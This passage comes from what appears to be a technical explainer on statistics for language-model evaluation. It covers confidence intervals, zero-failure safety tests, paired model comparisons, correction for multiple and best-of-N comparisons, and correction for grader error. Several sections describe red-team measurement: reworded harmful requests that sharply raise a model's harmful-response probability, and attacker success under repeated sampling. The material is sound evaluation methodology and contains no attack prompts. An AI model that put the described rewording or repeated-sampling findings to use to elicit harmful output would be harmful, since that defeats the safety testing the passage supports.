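Suppose a model has an ability of 1.5 and σ is 2. Its probability of success is 1/(1 + e⁻¹·⁵) = 82% on a question of average difficulty, 38% on a question one standard deviation harder, and 97% on a question one standard deviation easier. Harder questions lower the probability more than easier ones raise it, so the model's generalized accuracy, averaged over the whole bell curve of difficulty, is about 71.5%. Converting the ability score directly into a percentage would give 82%, which is about 10 percentage points too high.

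The choice of random effect determines which population the result applies to. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used a GLMM to compare models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. It treated the papers as a random effect and the questions as fixed, so the comparison extends to other papers like those 200, but only for the same questions.

Keller and colleagues tested their 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). They also applied the GLMM to simulated data. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave similar estimates to averaging repeated runs, but with narrower intervals.

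The regression also showed details that an average score hides, such as that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the models and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% on both a task about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. On the penguin task, their answers to each question were more consistent across runs, but their performance varied more across questions. An evaluator could therefore expect extra runs to help more on the fallacies task and extra questions more on the penguin task.

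The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple equation assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve and that each question is equally difficult for every model. If one model is unusually weak at chemistry, the equation will overestimate its chances of answering chemistry questions correctly. The analysis also needs several models or several runs. Adding models cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of questions.

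NIST notes that evaluators can check a GLMM's assumptions in some ways. They can plot the estimated difficulties to see whether they form one bell curve or two separate groups. They can also simulate new results from the fitted regression and compare them with the real ones. If the real data contain far more questions that every model fails than the simulated data do, the bell curve describes the difficulties poorly. Such questions may also have a wrong answer key. Evaluators can add terms for subject, or for each model's performance in each subject, and see whether the conclusions change. If the GLMM's accuracy estimate is far from the plain average, the regression is probably misspecified. An evaluator with one model and a few hundred questions is usually better off reporting a Wilson interval.

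### What a test without failures proves

For a harmful response or a dangerous coding error, the evaluator mainly needs an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, its chance of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is known as the *rule of three*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in medicine, where doctors need a limit on the risk of complications that have not yet occurred. If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. The upper limit of a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data is 1.2%, because that interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

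The failure rate may be far lower than the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. But passing the test does not show that the rate is much below 1%, because a model that fails once in 200 uses would complete 300 trials without a failure about 22% of the time.

Smaller limits need many more trials:

| Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed, all without failure | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
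|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 1 |

With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,400 trials. The evaluator must fix the number of trials in advance or use a method designed for repeated checking, because adding trials after each failure until the limit looks acceptable would reduce the actual confidence below the stated 95%.

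Evaluators often test for many kinds of failure. If one set of 300 trials shows no failure of any kind, the 1% limit applies to all kinds combined. But if the evaluator runs 20 separate tests of 300 trials, one for each kind, each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all 20 failure rates are below 1%, the evaluator needs about 600 trials in each test.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test without failures should change an evaluator's beliefs. If the evaluator initially thinks a model's rate of harmful responses is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, then 520 prompts with no harmful responses lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers that probability only to about 44%. When the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000 and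 the other is half as large, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not halve the odds of the higher rate.

A skilled attempt to provoke failures can be much more informative than an ordinary prompt. Kaur imagines a procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If unsafe models cause harm on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, one failed attempt by this procedure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without harm. A procedure that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model would provide no evidence at all. Nobody knows these success rates for a real procedure. Such a test also doesn't estimate how often the model will fail in ordinary use.

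### Why repeating one prompt is not enough

All these calculations assume independent trials, and 300 runs of one prompt are not independent trials of the model's behavior across prompts. They bound the failure rate on that prompt alone. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 1%, but three tests of the same size would perform differently, as the table shows.

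| Test of 300 runs | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 300 random prompts, 1 run each | 5% |
| 30 random prompts, 10 runs each | 74% |
| 1 random prompt, 300 runs | 99% |

Published results do not always make the unit clear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by developers. One from OpenAI counted repeated attempts at a single task, while one from Anthropic counted tasks scored by pass@30. Readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the true rate from a "0%" reported without the number of trials, and the figure may be a small rate rounded down.

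Prompts with the same meaning can have very different failure rates. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were not designed to trick the models under test. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that does not reason at length, was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewording. Repeating the original prompt thousands of times would almost certainly not have revealed this risk.

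Repetition does matter when failures on a given prompt are rare. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of them. When it answered each 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful response to 74%. However, a program judged the responses, and its mistakes also accumulate with repetition. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests even if the model never did anything harmful. The researchers acknowledge that such judges make errors.

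### Extrapolating to failures too rare to observe

Some researchers use methods that try to predict rare failures from more common ones. These methods need far fewer trials than the rule of three, but they rely on assumptions in place of the missing data.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) predicts how many harmful requests will succeed if an attacker tries each one many times. It assumes that the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, which it fits to a small number of attempts. The prediction depends heavily on the shape of that distribution. With parameters 1 and 99, the average request succeeds 1% of the time, and about 91% of requests will succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. With parameters 0.1 and 9.9, the average is still 1%, but only 37% will succeed at least once, because most requests have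 almost no chance. One attempt per request cannot distinguish these cases. A few repeated attempts can help, but they provide little information about the requests with very small probabilities, on which the prediction for many attempts depends.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how bad the worst prompt will be when a model receives many more prompts than the evaluator tested. They first estimate each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, p, which is the chance that one response to it will show the unwanted behavior. They then convert it to a score,

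ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ. Extending the line gives the score, and so the elicitation probability, of the worst prompt expected among a larger number. The justification comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics which shows that the highest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few standard patterns. The straight line corresponds to one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution.

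For example, suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in a thousand has 1 in 100,000. The exponent shrinks by a sixth, from 6 to 5, and the method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 1 in 15,000, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 3,000.

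Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 72% of cases, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

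Most of these experiments used token probabilities to calculate the chance of one specific harmful text, which an evaluator usually cannot do with a reasoning model. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku needed only the model's responses. The researchers sampled 100 responses to each prompt, or 500 if fewer than ten prompts had produced the behavior, and checked them for a keyword. These forecasts were much more accurate, typically within a factor of 1.5 of the true probability, but this version needs prompts that have already produced the behavior at least once. If the evaluator sees no failures, every estimated probability is zero and there is no line to extend.

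The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in use, and that the pattern in the top ten scores continues. Jones and colleagues checked whether the pattern continues over increases of up to a thousandfold. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that a test may miss a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million is of that kind, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while ten billion uses will include about a hundred. The paper's remedy is to make the model's worst failures easier to forecast through training, which requires the ability to train the model.

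*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of severe behavior using only the model's responses. The method generates random prompts with a second model, keeps those that lead to the most severe responses, and creates variations of them. It repeats this until enough responses reach the chosen level of severity. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and 30% of the prompts reach that level after three rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. As few as 200 prompts were enough to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long responses.

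This works for length because the search can move gradually from long responses to longer ones. If a failure appears without any milder version beforehand, the search has no intermediate results to build on. The prompts are also strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical procedure rather than written by people, and changing the second model changes the estimated probability. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use.

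Two other methods require access to a model's weights, so black-box evaluators can't use them. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the activations of very small models to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

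## Comparing models and reading published comparisons

People often run evaluations to choose between models, so they need to know the difference between two scores. Separate intervals around each score are a poor way to judge that difference. If both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference and requires no extra data.

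### Pairing the questions

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 200 questions once. A gets 150 right (75%) and B gets 136 right (68%).

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 126 | 24 |
| A wrong | 10 | 40 |

Let dᵢ be A's score on question i minus B's. It is 1 on the 24 questions that only A got right, −1 on the 10 that only B got right, and 0 on the other 166. The average of these differences is the gap of 7 points, and the usual formula for the standard error applies to them as it would to any list of scores. Their variance is 34/200 − 0.07² = 0.165, so

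SE(paired) = √(0.165 / 200) = 2.9 points.

The 95% interval for the gap runs from 1.4 to 12.6 points, which excludes zero.

An evaluator who ignored the pairing would add the variances of the two models' scores, 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.405. The standard error would then be 4.5 points and the interval would run from −1.8 to 15.8, which includes zero. The two calculations differ by a covariance term:

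Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when the models tend to get the same questions right. Here both are right on 63% of the questions, compared with 0.75 × 0.68 = 51% if their mistakes were unrelated. The covariance is the difference, 0.12, and subtracting twice that from 0.405 gives 0.165. An unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores, so it affects the gap much less. If the models were tested on separate sets of questions, each set would need about 490 questions to measure the gap as precisely.

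If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, A alone would have been right about 48 times and B alone about 34 times. The gap would still be 7 points, but pairing would not have reduced the standard error.

For right-or-wrong marks, the *sign test* gives an exact p-value without assuming a bell curve. It ignores the 166 questions on which the models tied. If neither model were better, each of the 34 disagreements would be equally likely to favor A or B. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 in either direction, which is 0.024. Wang shows that the sign test, the paired formula and a bootstrap that resamples questions give essentially the same answer on large tests.

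The sign test doesn't work for partial credit if the size of the differences matters. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, includes a permutation test for such cases. The test repeatedly flips the sign of each dᵢ at random and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Both tests assume independent questions. If several questions share a source, the evaluator should instead apply the clustered formula to the differences.

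### Overlapping intervals

The separate 95% intervals in this example are 69% to 81% for A and 62% to 74% for B. They overlap, so a reader might conclude that the models are tied, although the paired test detected a difference.

Two intervals stop overlapping only when the gap is larger than their half-widths added together, here 6.0 + 6.5 = 12.5 points. That threshold is too strict even for models tested on different questions, because one score is unlikely to be far too low while the other is far too high. The correct threshold is 1.96 × 4.5 = 8.8 points for separate tests and 5.6 for the paired test. On the paired test, any gap between 5.6 and 12.5 points would be significant even though the intervals overlap. If the intervals don't overlap, the gap is significant, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two scores' standard errors.

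### Repeated runs in a comparison

Pairing removes the luck that both models share, which comes from the choice of questions. It cannot remove the randomness in their answers, because each model generates its own. Let W_A and W_B be the models' within-question variances, and let D be the variance, from question to question, of the difference between their expected scores. With K runs per model,

variance of the average difference = (D + (W_A + W_B)/K) / n.

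If W_A and W_B are both 0.07 in the example, D is 0.165 − 0.14 = 0.025, so most of the remaining variance comes from randomness in the answers.

| Standard error, 200 questions | 1 run | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A's accuracy | 3.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Gap, different questions | 4.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Gap, same questions | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |

Ten runs of each question reduce the error in A's accuracy by less than a fifth but halve the error in the paired gap. An evaluator with a fixed set of questions may therefore have good reason to repeat them when comparing models, even if repetition would add little precision to an estimate of one model's accuracy.

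Wang measured how often this happens in practice. The study, first released in December 2025 and since revised, separates *prediction noise* (from the answers), *data noise* (from the choice of questions) and *total noise* (from both). Wang used a method he calls *all-pairs comparison*, calculating the paired standard error for every pair of models on each benchmark, more than 100,000 in all, and looking for patterns among pairs with similar scores.

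HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, illustrates the possible gains. The table gives Wang's figures for typical models that solve about half the problems. "Averaging" means averaging over enough runs to remove most of the prediction noise.

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
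| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, data noise was typically less than half as large as prediction noise. It was about a sixth as large in a SWE-bench Verified comparison of two training methods applied to the same starting checkpoint (a saved version of a model). With one set of answers per model, the gap between those two models was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging the scores over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a difference.

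The balance depends on the settings. On the coding test CRUXEval, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8, but data noise dominated at 0.2. Wang's finding is also compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that differences between questions caused most of the variance in a single model's score. Pairing cancels much of that variance when the same questions are hard for both models.

To estimate D from a few runs, the evaluator takes the variance of the average differences and subtracts the leftover noise, (W_A + W_B)/K, as with B for a single model. When Wang left out this correction in a test with five runs per question on MATH-500, the estimate of the data variance was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The evaluator should also calculate W_A and W_B question by question, not from the variation in whole-test scores. In a simulation with 100 questions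 and five runs, the estimate based on whole-test scores had about 500 times the variance.

With enough runs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, on each of which model A is right 60% of the time and model B 61% of the time. In a single run, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of 7 points, too large to detect B's advantage. Thousands of runs would establish the advantage, but it would still be only one point. If users took a majority vote of many runs on each question, both models would score close to 100%. The evaluator has to decide separately whether the gap is large enough to matter for the intended use.

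### Judging a gap from published scores

Readers of a published comparison often have only the two scores, so they cannot calculate the covariance. Wang found that the total noise in a paired comparison is nevertheless predictable on most benchmarks. With one run per question,

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √[ p(1 − p) / n ],

where p is the accuracy of either model. In the example, this gives 3.1 points, close to the true figure of 2.9. As a rule of thumb, then, a gap is significant if it is larger than the half-width of one model's own 95% interval. For models near 75%, that means about 4 points on a test of 500 questions, 8 or 9 points on 100 questions and 15 or 16 points on the 30 problems of AIME.

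Wang explains this with a simple model of question difficulty. Suppose two equally good models have the same probability u of answering a given question correctly, and that u varies between questions according to a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. This distribution is U-shaped, so on most questions the models are either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The difference between their scores on a question has variance 2u(1 − u), which averages to exactly p(1 − p) over the distribution. Real models do not have identical probabilities, but at low temperatures they also tend to be less random than the Beta distribution implies, and on CRUXEval the two effects roughly balanced.

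The rule has exceptions. When models do little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, their right answers are mostly unrelated, so the noise is closer to the unpaired figure, which is about 1.4 times as large. Two results on SWE-bench Verified were outliers because one system's developers applied a fixed filter to existing answers instead of generating new ones. Wang also notes an exception for chain-of-thought answers at low temperature, which is a reason to treat the rule as approximate for reasoning models. All of Wang's data come from tests that mark answers correct or incorrect, and the calculations do not allow for shared sources.

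Published error bars may not help in comparing models, because they can measure different things. The report on Meta's Llama 3 models gives unpaired intervals of around 7 points on either side of each HumanEval score. By that method, two models would have to differ by about 10 points (√2 × 7) for the difference to be statistically significant, and many in the report differ by less. The error bars published with Terminal-Bench, a test of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, were calculated from the variation between runs. Wang calls this incorrect because it ignores the choice of tasks. Such error bars are valid only for accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks.

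A single error bar per model also can't describe every comparison on a leaderboard. A small gap between two versions of the same model can be meaningful because they may succeed and fail on nearly the same questions, while the same gap between either version and a very different model may be noise. Wang therefore urges leaderboard operators to publish the noise for every pair of models, and to release per-question results so that others can calculate it.

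### The smallest gap a test can detect

Before testing, the evaluator should work out whether the test is large enough to find a gap of the size that matters. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level,

smallest detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE.

The 1.96 is the significance threshold, and the 0.84 is the extra distance needed to clear it in 80% of tests. The paired test of 200 questions has a standard error of 2.9 points, so it can reliably detect only gaps of 8 points or more. If the true gap were 3 points, the test would detect it about 18% of the time.

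A small test that finds a significant gap is likely to exaggerate it. This test calls a gap significant only if it is at least 5.6 points. If A's true lead is 3 points, every significant result in A's favor will show a lead nearly twice that size or larger. A reader who sees only the significant results from many small tests will overestimate how much the models differ.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of questions needed to detect a gap of δ:

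n = 2.8² × v / δ²,

where v is the variance of the differences. To detect a 3-point gap between models like A and B, the evaluator would need about 3,530 questions for each model if they answered different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 1,440 would be enough, or about 340 with ten runs per question. The last plan takes 3,400 calls to each model instead of 1,440, so it is better only if new questions are expensive.

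The evaluator can estimate v from a pilot or use Wang's rule that v is about p(1 − p). At an accuracy of 70%, the rule gives a v of about 0.21, so the evaluator needs about 1,830 questions.

### Showing that two models are equally good

Developers often want to show that a cheaper or faster model is as good as the one it would replace. Finding no significant difference does not show this, because a test with very few questions can fail to find one between almost any two models.

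An *equivalence test* requires positive evidence that the difference is small. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant in use, and then calculates a 90% interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the evaluator can claim that the models are equivalent to within that margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate, one to rule out that A is better by more than the margin and one to rule out that B is.

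Suppose another pair of models differs by 1 point on 200 questions, with the same standard error of 2.9 points. The 95% interval runs from −4.6 to 6.6, so the difference is not significant. The 90% interval runs from −3.7 to 5.7, so an evaluator with a 3-point margin cannot claim equivalence either. The 200 questions are too few to show either a difference or equivalence. With v = 0.165, the evaluator would need about 1,570 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence to within 3 points, even if the models were exactly equal.

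A buyer considering a cheaper model may not mind if it turns out to be better. The evaluator then needs only one of the two tests, the one that rules out the cheaper model being worse by more than the margin. This *non-inferiority test* needs about 1,130 questions under the same assumptions. In both cases the evaluator must choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always pick one wide enough to contain the interval.

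### Comparing many models

At a 5% significance level, an average of one in 20 comparisons of equally good models will wrongly show a significant difference. A leaderboard of nine models contains 36 pairs, so if all nine were equally good, an average of 1.8 pairs would still appear significantly different.

*Holm's method* limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, the evaluator raises it to match. For example, p-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.03 become 0.012, 0.04 and 0.04, all below 0.05. The result for models A and B would no longer be significant if it had the smallest p-value of three comparisons, because multiplying its unrounded p-value (about 0.024) by 3 gives 0.073. An evaluator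 screening many models might prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the reported differences.

Chandrahas applied Holm's method to published MMLU scores for nine models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama 3. The scores ranged from 69.4% to 89.9% on 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

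The case for dismissing those three gaps is weak. Without results for individual questions, Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test, and acknowledges that a paired test could find more of the gaps significant. By Wang's rule, all three gaps are at least three standard errors and would easily remain significant after the correction. The analysis shows how much such comparisons depend on whether evaluators publish their question-level results. It cannot establish whether the developers tested all nine models in the same way, and a difference in prompts could easily produce a one-point gap.

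Evaluators can also combine evidence from several benchmarks. Wang suggests dividing the gap on each benchmark by its standard error to get a z-score, adding the z-scores and dividing the total by the square root of the number of benchmarks. If model A leads on four benchmarks with z-scores of 1.5, 1.2, 1.8 and 1.1, none of the gaps is significant alone, but the combined score is 5.6/2 = 2.8, which gives p = 0.005. This works only if the evaluator includes every benchmark on which the models were compared. With ten unrelated benchmarks, a model has a 22% chance of a significant lead over an equally good model on at least one, and its developer could choose to report only that one.

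### Choosing the best of several versions

Developers often test many versions of a model, prompt or set of tools and report the highest score. Luck inflates that score, as it does when an evaluator picks the best of several temperatures.

Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 5.6 points better than it is, on average. The average overstatement is 3.5 points with five versions and 7.5 with 100. An ordinary confidence interval around the winning score does not account for this, because its formula is valid only if the score was not chosen for being high.

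The exaggeration is smaller when all the versions answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions raises every version's score, not just the winner's. If the scores had a correlation of 0.59, as they do for models A and B, the exaggeration would fall from 5.6 points to about 3.6. It is also smaller when some versions really are better than others.

A public leaderboard can have the same problem. If one developer privately tries 20 versions and publishes the best, while a competitor submits a single model, the first developer will tend to rank higher even if all the models are equally good. Readers cannot correct for this unless they know how many versions the developer tried.

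The remedy is to test the winner again on questions that were not used to choose it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for independent evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes when trying to get the best performance from a model. It suggests setting aside two to five questions for initial exploration, using 70–80% of the questions to tune prompts and settings, and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score.

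Those proportions suit a large test better than a small one. With 200 questions, holding out a quarter for the final score leaves 50, which raises the standard error for a model with 80% accuracy from 2.8 to 5.7 percentage points. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set is usually what matters. An evaluator choosing among only a few settings could tune on 50 questions and keep 150 for the final score.

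### What a report should contain

Two recent documents set out what evaluators should report. The first is NIST's *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), whose recommendations are voluntary. NIST released a draft on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The document was probably still a draft in early December 2026, because the announcements on NIST's website at that time did not mention a final version.

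Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that NIST's draft asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft in more detail. The draft recognizes that both the answers and the choice of questions add variation, and it warns that the analysis may not account for other sources, such as prompt format. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question as well as averages, and it describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want reports to include the variation between runs on each task, and they argue that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable capability.

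The second document is the International Network's guide. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network brings together government institutes and agencies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, and the guide appeared in July 2026. The guide recommends that evaluators use a power analysis to choose the number of questions, report some measure of uncertainty with every result, and record the settings they tried and discarded. Those records would let readers judge how much selection went into a score.

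The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that evaluators should always mark every model's answers in the same way. It allows prompts and settings to differ if the purpose is to find out the best that each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. This seems reasonable, but the result then depends partly on how much tuning each model received. If a developer spends a week improving the prompt for its own model and uses a standard one for a competitor's, the comparison is unfair even if the scoring is identical.

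The guide does not cover how to interpret results, including how to decide whether one model beat another. To judge a comparison, a reader needs at least the following information.

| Information | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Numbers of questions, sources and runs | Check the standard error |
| Kind of accuracy the interval describes | Tell whether the result extends to other questions |
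| Paired gap with its interval | Judge the difference directly |
| Marks for each question and run | Repeat the analysis or compare other models |
| All models, versions and benchmarks tried | Correct for multiple comparisons and selection |
| Model version, provider, date, prompts and settings | Repeat the test under the same conditions |
| Rules and margins chosen before the test | See which decisions came after the results |

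The easiest way to satisfy the last row is *preregistration*, which means writing down the planned experiments and analysis before collecting data. The network's guide describes it as best practice for AI evaluations. An evaluator can still run unplanned analyses but should label them as such, because a pattern noticed in the data needs a new test to confirm it.

Most published benchmarks fall well short of this. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16.0% of the papers they reviewed, or about 71 of 445. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so practice may have improved. The figure is approximate, because when two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement across all the review's questions was only moderate. Language research has long had this problem. Chandrahas cites a 2018 survey by Dror and colleagues, which found that researchers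 in computational linguistics routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests, and a 2020 study by Card and colleagues, which found that many standard test sets were too small to detect the improvements that papers claimed.

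## Correcting for errors in the grader and the answer key

Every interval so far depends on the marks being correct, but graders make mistakes, and so do the people who write answer keys. These mistakes can bias the score, and a larger test then only narrows the interval around the wrong value, as with biased question selection. If a model's true accuracy is 82.4% but a faulty grader gives it 80% on average, the 95% interval from 10,000 questions runs from about 79.2% to 80.8% and excludes the true value.

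### Working back from the observed score

Two numbers describe a grader that marks answers right or wrong. *Sensitivity* is the share of right answers that it marks right, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If the model's true accuracy is θ, the grader correctly accepts some of the right answers and mistakenly accepts some of the wrong ones, so on average

observed = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

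Solving for θ gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which dates from 1978 and came from work on medical screening tests:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.90 and an observed score of 80%, the corrected accuracy is 0.70/0.85 = 82.4%.

This grader rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. The two kinds of mistake cancel out for a model with a true accuracy of two thirds. More accurate models score too low, and less accurate ones score too high. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 30% would score 35.5%.

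Grading errors also shrink the observed gap between models. Each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.85 points to the observed score, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5. Dividing the observed gap by 0.85 corrects it but increases its standard error in the same proportion, so the gap is no more statistically significant. If the variance of the marks is unchanged, the evaluator needs about 38% more questions to detect the gap with the same power than with an error-free grader.

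### How uncertainty about the grader widens the interval

The evaluator usually has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a batch of answers that both the grader and human experts have marked. Let q₁ be the sensitivity, q₀ the specificity and p the observed score on n test answers. If the calibration set contains m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

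[ p(1 − p)/n + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ ] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)².

Suppose the grader marks 1,000 test answers, and experts mark another 200 answers from the same model and find about 165 right and 35 wrong. The standard error is 1.3 points for the raw score and 2.5 for the corrected score, which has a 95% interval from about 77.5% to 87.2%. Even with unlimited test questions, the corrected score's standard error would be 2.0 points, because the 200 expert-marked answers give limited information about the grader.

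Using a language model as the grader, or "judge", makes this problem common. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), researchers routinely report a judge's raw scores without correction or confidence intervals. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers each time. The ordinary confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracies where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out. The corrected interval, with small adjustments for sample size, contained it about 95% of the time.

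They also tried the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini predicted the votes for six older models, with 10% of the human votes as the calibration set. Over 100 random splits of the data, the intervals covered the models' win rates 95% to 99% of the time, but their average widths were 18 to 27 points, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

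The correction is especially fragile when the outcome is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In 164 calibration pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If such a grader flagged 5% of a large collection of pairs as similar, the corrected figure would be only 2.2%, and if it flagged 3%, the corrected figure would be slightly negative. The specificity is estimated from only three errors, so one more or one fewer would change these results considerably. The study accounted for this uncertainty by resampling the papers and drawing new values of sensitivity and specificity in each of 10,000 bootstrap samples. The same procedure would suit an evaluator who uses a judge to count rare harmful responses.

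### When the grader favors one model

So far we have assumed that the grader treats every model alike. Lee and colleagues note that a judge's decisions may also depend on the length or style of a response. Suppose models A and B both have a true accuracy of 80%, and the grader accepts 95% of each model's right answers. It accepts 10% of A's wrong answers but 30% of B's, because B writes longer and more confident explanations. A will score 78% and B 82%. On a large test this gap would be highly statistically significant, even though the models are equally accurate.

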